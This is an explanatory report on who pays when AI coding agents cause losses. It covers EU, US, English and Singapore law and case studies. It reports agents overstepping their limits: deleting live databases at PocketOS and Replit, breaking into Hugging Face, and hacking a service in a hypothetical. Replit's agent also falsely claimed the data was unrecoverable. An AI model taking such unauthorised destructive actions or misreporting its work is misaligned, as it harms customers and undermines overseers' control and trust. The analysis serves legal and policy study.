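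Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The recitals describe the test more loosely, so a change in the risk profile alone might be enough.

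This definition could decide which law applies to older software. Suppose the photo company had launched its program in 2020 and added the deletion routine in 2027. If the addition is a substantial modification, the program counts as newly supplied in 2027 and the new rules apply. If it isn't, the company could argue that the 1985 rules still apply, and the users would again face the dispute over whether software is a product.

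If several companies are liable under the directive for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so users could recover the full amount from whichever is easiest to sue. The photo company can't reduce what it owes because someone else's mistake contributed to the loss, even if that party isn't liable under the directive. A user's negligence can reduce the payment, for example if the user failed to install an update that would have prevented the loss. Failing to keep a backup is less certain to count, particularly if the user was paying the company to store the photos.

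After paying the users, the photo company could seek a contribution under national law from any other company liable under the directive. If Vendor B supplied only a tool that wasn't defective, the photo company would have only its contract claim, which the cap limits to €6,000.

Even if Vendor B is liable, that cap might still apply, because the directive forbids such limits only on claims by the injured person. Users could then claim their full loss from Vendor B, while the photo company could recover at most €6,000 from it. How the companies share the loss might depend on which one the users sued.

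If a manufacturer agrees by contract not to seek money from a micro or small enterprise that supplies a software component, national law must honour the agreement. The supplier's size is measured when it first puts the component on the market, and its partner and linked companies are counted, so a small subsidiary of a large group may not qualify. Users can still sue the supplier directly.

### Obtaining evidence and proving a claim

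Users must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have the company's records, so the directive helps them in two ways.

Once a user has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who can see a document. The law firm Freshfields warns that disclosure could extend to source code, algorithms and training data. Defendants may also have to compile evidence into a new document or present it in an understandable form, so delivering thousands of pages of raw logs might not be enough.

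The directive's disclosure rules apply only between the parties to the case. If users sue only the photo company, they can't use these rules to obtain the session log that Vendor B holds. They would need to sue Vendor B as well or rely on national rules about evidence from third parties.

Users also benefit from presumptions, which let a court assume that something is true until the defendant disproves it:

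| What the court presumes | When it does so |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use |
| The defect caused the damage | The defect is established and typically causes this kind of damage |
| Either or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and the user shows that what they can't prove is likely |

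Users might need little technical evidence against the photo company, because deleting photos that have no duplicate looks like an obvious malfunction, and lost photos are the typical result.

A claim against Vendor B would probably need the presumption for complex cases. The recitals mention that the inner workings of an AI system are difficult to explain, and users could show that proof is difficult without explaining how the agent works. They would still have to show that the agent was probably defective, or that its defect probably caused the loss. The presumptions also don't settle whether source code is a component, because that is a question of law.

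### What missing logs would mean

If Vendor B has its session log and refuses a valid order to disclose it, the court must presume that Vendor B's product was defective. Vendor B could try to prove otherwise, but this would be hard without the log.

The position is less clear if Vendor B never kept the log, or deleted it before the dispute. The duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a log that doesn't exist arguably isn't. National law sets the penalties for failing to disclose evidence, so countries may treat deletion differently.

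A missing log can also create a presumption when the law requires a product to be able to record its operation and the product can't. The AI Act's logging duties could lead to this presumption once they apply, though probably not for the photo company's program.

Under these rules, a company that keeps no logs would have no records with which to rebut a presumption, even though it would also have nothing embarrassing to disclose. The photo company and Vendor A would both be safer keeping the original commits.

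Written reviews after an accident also carry a risk of disclosure. Many EU countries don't protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers from disclosure, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An internal report on what went wrong with the photos could therefore reach the users.

### When and where the new rules apply

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 originally applied to products supplied "after 9 December 2026", but the 1985 directive continues to cover only products supplied before that date. Read literally, neither directive covered products first supplied on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, closed the gap by changing the text to "after 8 December 2026".

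When Reed Smith reviewed countries' progress in the summer, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and seven had taken first steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry has a draft, but Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had not put a bill before parliament. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so if a country misses the deadline, its users may have to rely on the old national law for now. Courts must still interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

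Countries generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Reed Smith identifies several differences:

- **Undiscoverable defects:** Finland will continue to hold manufacturers liable even if nobody could have discovered the defect. Germany keeps the defence, except for genetic engineering products.
- **Difficulty of proof:** Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier to obtain the presumption for complex cases. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.
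- **Disclosure:** Some countries are writing new rules, while others rely at least partly on their existing procedures.
- **Distributors:** Denmark proposes to keep its own rule, under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous.

National rules on non-material loss also differ, and these may matter more to the photo company's users than anything on the list.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

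People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must usually prove negligence under national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault and causation easier to prove in these cases.

The proposal divided lawmakers from the start. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that a liberal member of the European Parliament (MEP) called it "profoundly unnecessary" because stakeholders knew of no case that existing law didn't cover. Axel Voss, the centre-right MEP in charge of the file, replied that the proposal would harmonise 27 national systems. A study for Parliament went further and recommended a regulation on liability for all software, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*.

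The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal. Voss told Euronews (2025) that this would create a "Wild West" benefiting only big technology companies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025 and gives the Commission's reason as "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

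The argument resumed in Parliament on 22 October 2026. It split the parties that support the Commission's president, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and wanted AI companies treated the same way. Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover harm that AI systems cause during development and testing.

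Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari's main economic argument was that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that it had supported the AI Liability Directive but that national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had made a similar argument at a summit in Dublin the week before, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

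Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, told Jahangir's programme that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. This is a good answer to Kokalari, because rules for preventing harm don't determine who pays when they fail. Síkela's point about product liability is stronger. Users who lost private photos can already claim compensation from the photo company without proving fault, so a new law would add little for them unless the company couldn't pay.

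A new law could matter more to a photographer who lost clients' pictures, or to a business harmed by somebody else's agent. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in summer 2026. Hugging Face is a company, so it couldn't claim for its own losses under the Product Liability Directive. A developer can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover harm during testing. Easier proof of fault would help in these cases, but it would not make Vendor B liable if its agent had acted reasonably in removing the guard.

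## Liability in the United States, England and Singapore

The United States, England and Singapore have no equivalent of the EU's new directive. If the photo company and its users were in one of these countries, the users would usually have to prove that somebody broke a contract or failed to take reasonable care.

### Negligence in American law

American liability law comes mainly from state courts and statutes, so it varies. A negligence claim generally has three main elements, apart from the harm itself:

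- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to protect people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have.
- **Causation:** the carelessness caused the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.

The photo company would struggle to defend itself. It stored its users' photos, and it released a program that deletes files without first checking how the program handled an unreadable file.

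A claim against Vendor B is harder, because Vendor B never dealt with the users and its agent's mistake doesn't prove that anyone at Vendor B was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for all of these are still developing.

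Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining how an AI system works, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. A similar inference would help users against the photo company, because a careful storage company doesn't normally delete photos that have no duplicate. It would help less against Vendor B, whose agent made only one of the changes that combined to cause the loss.

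Most states also have an economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied it to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The businesses couldn't recover from the gas company because they had suffered no injury or property damage.

The users' claims would depend largely on whether a court treated a digital photo as property, which isn't settled across the states. The photo company has a bigger problem, because the €90,000 it paid to users is a financial loss. The rule could leave it with only its contract claim against Vendor B, which is capped at €6,000. It could instead seek a contribution from Vendor B, but usually only if Vendor B was itself liable to the users.

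### Is software a product?

American courts haven't settled whether software is a product, so users may be unable to rely on strict product liability. The American Law Institute's 1998 summary of product liability law defines products mainly as tangible items, but includes other things whose distribution and use are similar enough. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its output.

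More rulings may follow. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order covers case management and doesn't decide whether ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both strict product liability and negligence, so the negligence claims could survive a ruling that ChatGPT isn't a product.

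Even a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would not settle whether Vendor B is liable, because Vendor B's agent edited another company's product. Under the component parts doctrine, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Vendor A's routine was safe when its agent wrote it. Users could argue that Vendor B played a substantial part in the integration because its agent worked directly on the program's code, but Vendor B would reply that it supplied a tool, not a component.

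Congress could answer part of this question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. It had not become law by August 2026, when Axios described a law against non-consensual intimate images as the main federal AI law so far. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Other bills cover online platforms' duties to children and are unlikely to help people who lose data through faulty code.

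### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Under the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), "it shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Under AB 316, claimants must still prove their case, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

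Srinivasan points out that AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact. Read literally, it would stop the photo company from using the autonomy of either vendor's agent as a defence, because the company used both. Vendor B couldn't rely on its own agent's autonomy either. But Vendor A neither developed nor used Vendor B's agent, so it could presumably still blame that agent for the loss, and Vendor B could still blame the library upgrade.

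### How states divide the loss

If a jury finds several parties at fault, it usually gives each a percentage. States differ on whether a party must pay more than its percentage when another can't pay. Suppose the photo company is bankrupt, a court has found Vendor B negligent, and the whole €90,000 counts as measurable monetary loss:

| State | Vendor B owes if 30 per cent at fault | Vendor B owes if 60 per cent at fault |
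|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts: joint and several liability | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| California: joint and several liability for monetary losses, but not for distress | €90,000 | €90,000 |
| Texas: joint and several liability only above 50 per cent | €27,000 | €90,000 |
| Florida: each party generally pays only its own share | €27,000 | €54,000 |

With the same facts and verdict, users could recover all of their loss in one state and less than a third in another.

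### Does delegation between vendors need new rules?

Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume a single agent, whose developer is known and which a person authorised to act. Suppose instead that Vendor A's agent had called in Vendor B's agent without anyone at the photo company knowing. Three legal doctrines would then be hard to apply:

- **Component parts:** the doctrine assumes that somebody chose the components in advance. A court would have to decide whether Vendor A had assembled a product from parts it never selected.
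- **Employer's liability:** American law can make an employer or other principal pay for what someone did on its behalf. Extending this to AI agents would require a principal who authorised the action, and nobody authorised this combination.
- **Joint liability:** users would have to show what each vendor contributed, which they couldn't do without a record of what passed between the agents.

Srinivasan makes three proposals. Regulators should require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, its developer, its instructions and its output. Each agent should have a verifiable identity that can be traced to its developer. Legislators should state how to divide liability when no person chose the combination. They could impose joint and several liability, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise.

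The original photo case suggests that the third proposal is as important as the first two. Srinivasan calls missing records the central problem, but in this case everyone knows what happened and it is still unclear who should pay. The presumption she suggests wouldn't help, because the company chose both vendors and no agent coordinated the work.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that ordinary tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, needs only targeted refinements. In Herbosch's view, most AI resembles traditional products, and distinct problems arise mainly with highly complex systems and with systems whose benefits go largely to outsiders.

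Herbosch compares uncertain causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where courts reach decisions even though nobody can be sure that proper treatment would have cured the patient. The same reasoning might apply to the invented reruns of Vendor B's agent, in which instructions that mentioned the upgrade cut removals of the guard from 60 to 15 per cent of runs. If mentioning the upgrade never caused a removal, it would have prevented three quarters of them. That could persuade a court that the poor instructions more likely than not caused the original removal, even though nobody can be certain. Users would still need to show that Vendor B should have told its agent about the upgrade.

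Herbosch also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from a product's intended design. This would help claimants in the many states where proving a design defect requires showing a reasonable safer alternative. If Vendor B's agent removed necessary guards because its training data included too few library upgrades, users wouldn't have to propose a better design for the agent.

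Herbosch seems closer to right about the photo case, because a court could ask ordinary questions about whether the company tested its program and whether Vendor B tested its agent. Srinivasan's proposals are more useful for chains of agents that nobody chose. Herbosch could accept at least some of these proposals, since such chains are a good example of the highly complex systems that may need different treatment.

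### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits over the attack on Hugging Face may test parts of this law. In one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law and relies on AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its agents' autonomy. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

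The lawsuit could produce an early ruling on AB 316, but it won't show how to divide liability between vendors, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. LASST is asking for injunctions rather than damages, so the court also won't have to put a price on the harm.

The case might also end before the court interprets AB 316. Hugging Face suffered the attack, whereas LASST's claimed injury is the time its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about it. A court could decide that this injury isn't enough to let LASST sue. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", and AB 316 doesn't prove what the company knew by removing a defence.

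California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a separate lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

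If the court accepts that argument, claimants in other cases could argue that they needn't show a company predicted exactly what its agent would do. Users could say that Vendor B should have expected its agent to remove some necessary guards, even if nobody could have predicted that it would remove this one. But the state's claims are still allegations, and it is seeking penalties and court orders, so even a win would not show how courts would compensate victims.

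The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a state government has this much trouble obtaining records, photo users would probably have even more trouble.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic told potential investors that customers and users might bring claims over its agents' actions and that the law was uncertain, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The prospectus also mentioned uncertainty about contract protections, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic's own terms cap what it owes customers, but the company evidently isn't sure that such protections will always hold.

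However, the warning is weak evidence that courts will hold vendors liable. Companies that sell shares must disclose risks, and they have good reason to list too many rather than too few. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors fill 93 of the public filing's 335 pages.

### England

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on harm that nobody intended. It concludes that existing law can largely deal with such harm. The statement doesn't bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

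Contracts come first, and negligence applies where there is no contract. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises how the statement treats different parties:

- A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm.
- The developer of a narrowly targeted application is also likely to be liable.
- The developer of a general-purpose model is usually unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others didn't test enough.

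The photo company fits the first description. Vendor B is closer to the second, because it sells an agent for the specific job of reviewing code. The model developer behind that agent fits the third. Vendor B might still have taken reasonable care, and the law firm Slaughter and May explains that when no one is at fault, whoever suffered the loss usually bears it.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. Vendor B could therefore cite the employee's approval in its defence. If the employee reviewed the code carelessly, the company could be vicariously liable, meaning that it must pay for the employee's negligence even if it wasn't negligent itself. It can't be vicariously liable for Vendor B's agent, because vicarious liability requires wrongdoing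 by a legal person, which the agent is not.

Financial losses are hard to recover in England too. English courts usually award damages for purely financial loss only if the defendant had taken on responsibility towards the claimant, and Vendor B made no promise to the users. The courts have also been reluctant to treat electronic data as property that someone can possess.

Users have a better claim against the photo company under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. If a business supplies digital content that damages a consumer's other digital content, it must repair the damage or pay compensation, provided that reasonable care would have prevented the damage. Strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely because, as Whittaker reports, pure software probably doesn't count as "goods" under that Act. The Law Commission plans to review the 1987 Act.

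### Material contribution and contribution claims

Material contribution is a way to prove causation, while a contribution claim is a demand that another liable party pay its share.

A claimant can sometimes rely on material contribution when several parties broke a duty of care and together caused one harm, but no single party's act was necessary or enough to cause it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) describe the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that carelessly pollute a river. The principle is easier to see with three plants, if any two would have raised the pollution to a harmful level. No single plant's pollution would then have been necessary, because the other two would have done the harm anyway, but a court could still hold all three liable.

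Users wouldn't need to rely on material contribution in the original photo case, because each lapse was necessary for the loss. In the altered case, once the employee missed the danger, either the guard's removal or the upgrade would have been enough to cause the loss, so neither was necessary. Material contribution might therefore let users claim against Vendor B. But the missed review was still necessary, so Vendor B could argue that the principle doesn't apply when there is an ordinary but-for cause. According to Mishcon de Reya, the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why courts couldn't use material contribution for harm caused by AI, but no court has decided a case like this one.

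After paying the users, the photo company could claim a contribution from Vendor B under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. It would have to show that Vendor B was also liable to the users for the same damage. The court would then set a share it considered fair given each party's responsibility. If it set 25 per cent, Vendor B would owe €22,500. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin caution that contracts can limit such claims, so Vendor B would probably argue that it owed no more than its €6,000 cap.

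### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 legal specialists from government, universities, law firms and businesses, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions but doesn't recommend a policy. Most of the specialists thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, though proving a claim would be difficult and expensive.

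The group considered a hypothetical case in which Alice tells her assistant agent to book a popular class at midnight. The agent needs her details, but the cloud service that stores them is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before taking important steps, but she is asleep and the class may soon be full, so it hacks the cloud service without asking. The hack causes further downtime and leaks other people's data, which leads to identity theft.

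Everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, and then the victims would have no negligence claim. The photo case is easier because the company skipped an obvious test. Foreseeability is also easier to show. As the IMDA paper explains, courts generally require the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. Lost photos are an obvious risk of a program that deletes photos, even if nobody expected this combination of changes.

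A claim against Vendor B would be less certain. Singapore's courts use the same basic test of duty for physical and financial loss, so users might not have to prove that a photo is property. But they would have to show a close enough relationship with Vendor B. The group worried that a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. Singapore's product liability law wouldn't help, because it covers only narrow categories, such as consumer goods that fail specified safety standards.

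Some members thought it almost impossible to prove what went wrong inside a trained model, because no fixed number of examples makes training adequate. Herbosch's proposal has the same problem, since a claimant would have to show that the training data was inadequate.

The group also discussed making several companies in the chain strictly liable. One company would compensate the victim and then recover shares from the others. The photo users would be paid sooner, while the company and Vendor B argued over their shares. Critics feared that liability would have no clear limit and would treat careful and careless companies alike. Others replied that even careful companies choose to release agents they know to be unpredictable. Possible compromises include a cap on liability, or strict liability only for high-risk uses or products sold to consumers.

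### The lost photos in the three systems

| | United States | England | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users' claim against the photo company** | Contract or negligence, though its terms may limit what it owes | Strong under consumer law | Contract or negligence |
| **Strict product liability for the program** | Unsettled | Unlikely | No |
| **Users' negligence claim against Vendor B** | Uncertain, partly because of the economic loss rule | Uncertain, especially if the loss is purely financial | Uncertain, because the relationship may be too distant |
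| **If both companies are liable** | Depends on the state | Either can owe the full amount | Either can owe the full amount |

In all three countries, the photo company would probably pay first and recover little from Vendor B. The differences between the countries' laws would matter most if the company went bankrupt. Users in England or Singapore who proved that Vendor B was negligent and liable to them could recover their whole loss from it, while users in Florida would usually recover only Vendor B's share. Without proof of negligence, users in England or Singapore would probably recover nothing from Vendor B, and American users would have to persuade a court that the vendor's agent, or the code the agent edited, was a defective product.

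## How blame was settled after software failures and faulty documents

Few public cases involve harm in work that several vendors' agents edited. The closest cases are software failures in which an agent damaged a live system, and documents that people wrote with AI tools and then passed to others. The companies involved in the software failures argued mostly in public posts, while courts settled some of the document disputes.

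### A database deleted in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system, when it found login details that didn't match. To fix this, it decided to delete a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it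 with a single command in nine seconds.

Four companies had a part in the loss:

| Company | Role | Its part in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | Agent's vendor | Its agent ran a destructive command that nobody had asked for |
| Anthropic | Model developer | Its model chose the command |
| Railway | Hosting company | Its system deleted the volume at once, with no confirmation and no undo |
| PocketOS | Customer | It kept a token with full access where the agent could read it |

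Crane blamed Anysphere, which had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, whose backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume. Crane postponed the question of whether the model developer was also responsible. As for PocketOS's own part, Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

Railway accepted some of this criticism. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a delete command sent directly to its systems took effect immediately. Crane had complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

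Railway also kept backups off site, and used them or other copies to recover all the data. It now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those of backups. Crane's post, written before the recovery, describes three months of reservations as gone, so an estimate based on that post alone would greatly overstate the loss.

The evidence was unusually good. Crane and Abdelwahab quote the same command and agree on how the agent got the token, but they disagree about how much Railway is to blame.

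Neither account mentions compensation. Crane had contacted lawyers, but a claim against Anysphere would have faced contract terms that leave most such risks with the customer. Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect cars.

### The agent's confession and the wrong company

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but it is much weaker evidence than the command, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not that explanation reflects what produced the earlier action.

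The confession may even be wrong about the rules. The main rule it quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. Anysphere could say that the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. It would then be unclear who should have written a better rule, since Crane says the agent's rules matched both Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own.

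Press coverage also misidentified Cursor's operator. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, states that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic". Anysphere operated Cursor, and Anthropic supplied the model, as other sentences in the article imply. Someone who relied on the error would send a complaint to the wrong company.

The companies behind an agent can also change. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, on 14 August 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Cursor Cutoff* (2026). OpenAI responded by proposing to withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November. The withdrawal could make it harder to replay an incident that involved one of those models.

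### Replit supplied everything

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was testing the agent and Replit's development platform. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Most of the record of this case is Lemkin's social media posts, which include the agent's replies. The agent wrote that it had ignored instructions to wait for human approval. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it himself. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time. Anyone assessing a loss should challenge such statements too, because a false report that data is unrecoverable could inflate the claim or stop people from trying to reduce the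 loss.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted responsibility within days. He wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and said Replit would separate test databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. A refund of what a customer paid for the service could be far less than the value of a lost database, but Lemkin had his data back by then.

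Replit could not blame another company as easily as Railway or Anysphere could, because it supplied the agent, the database and the tools for restoring the database. Even if another company had trained the model, Lemkin was Replit's customer and could take his complaint to Replit alone. The fixes were also easier to arrange because Replit controlled both the agent's permissions and the database.

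### Amazon and the Kiro agent

Amazon was both vendor and user of the AI agent involved in a December 2025 incident. Its engineers were using the agent, Kiro, on Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, which led to a 13-hour interruption, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which summarises a Financial Times report based on four unnamed people. Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it.

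The Financial Times' sources blamed the way Amazon used the agent. One said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". A copy of the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

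Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

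Both explanations could be true. If the engineer had held narrower permissions, Kiro couldn't have caused the interruption, and if Kiro had chosen a different action, the broad permissions might have done no harm. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, but this doesn't show that a person would have. "User error" also leaves unclear which user erred, since the engineer who ran Kiro may not have set the permissions. Blaming that engineer would resemble the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

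The parties also disagree about whether there was a second incident. The Decoder reports that several employees described one involving another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the Financial Times that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the event disrupted only something internal. Outsiders can't tell whether it did without Amazon's report, and no customer lost enough to make Amazon produce it in court.

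### How common are these failures?

In July and August 2026, Undo, a company that sells debugging software, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81 per cent said their organisation had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

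This is weak evidence that AI made outages more common. Large companies with complex, critical software have incidents anyway, and the 81 per cent figure comes without a matching figure for incidents linked to code that people wrote. A leader could also call an incident "linked" to AI without anyone having traced the fault, so the word "causes" in the article's title overstates the finding. Undo has a commercial interest in the result, because companies that worry about bugs are more likely to buy its product.

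The leaders also estimated that 35 per cent of AI-generated code reaches users before the engineering team fully understands it. Such estimates are hard to make accurately, but the figure is consistent with Romanchuk and Bondar's worry that people approve changes they haven't had time to understand. Ninety-three per cent of them said that an AI hallucination had led to a misdiagnosis of a problem's cause, which is another reason to test an AI system's explanation of a failure before blaming a vendor.

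### A brief that passed between two law firms

Lawyers have much more experience assigning blame for faulty documents. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), two law firms represented a woman who was suing her insurer in federal court. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to handle disputes over evidence. Wilner asked for a short brief on whether he should inspect documents the insurer wanted to keep confidential.

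The lawyers' sworn statements describe how they prepared it:

1. Trent Copeland, a senior lawyer at Ellis George, did research with three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He emailed an outline to the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI.
2. Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, used the outline to draft the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline.
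3. Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates, commented on the draft. He presumed that somebody would check the citations before filing.
4. Copeland's firm filed the brief on 14 April 2025 with his signature. He also assumed that somebody had checked it.

About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The false authorities initially persuaded Wilner, or at least intrigued him, and he discovered the problem only when he tried to read them. He asked the lawyers about two citations that afternoon. About two hours later they submitted a new version that fixed those two but still had about six other errors. The email they sent with it didn't mention AI.

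Wilner then ordered the lawyers to explain under oath who was responsible and whether they had used AI. They answered within three days. Copeland accepted blame for not disclosing the tools and for failing to have the citations checked, but he couldn't say whether a tool had returned false information or he had copied something incorrectly. K&L Gates had blocked lawyers without special training from using such tools, but AI-generated errors entered its draft through the other firm's outline.

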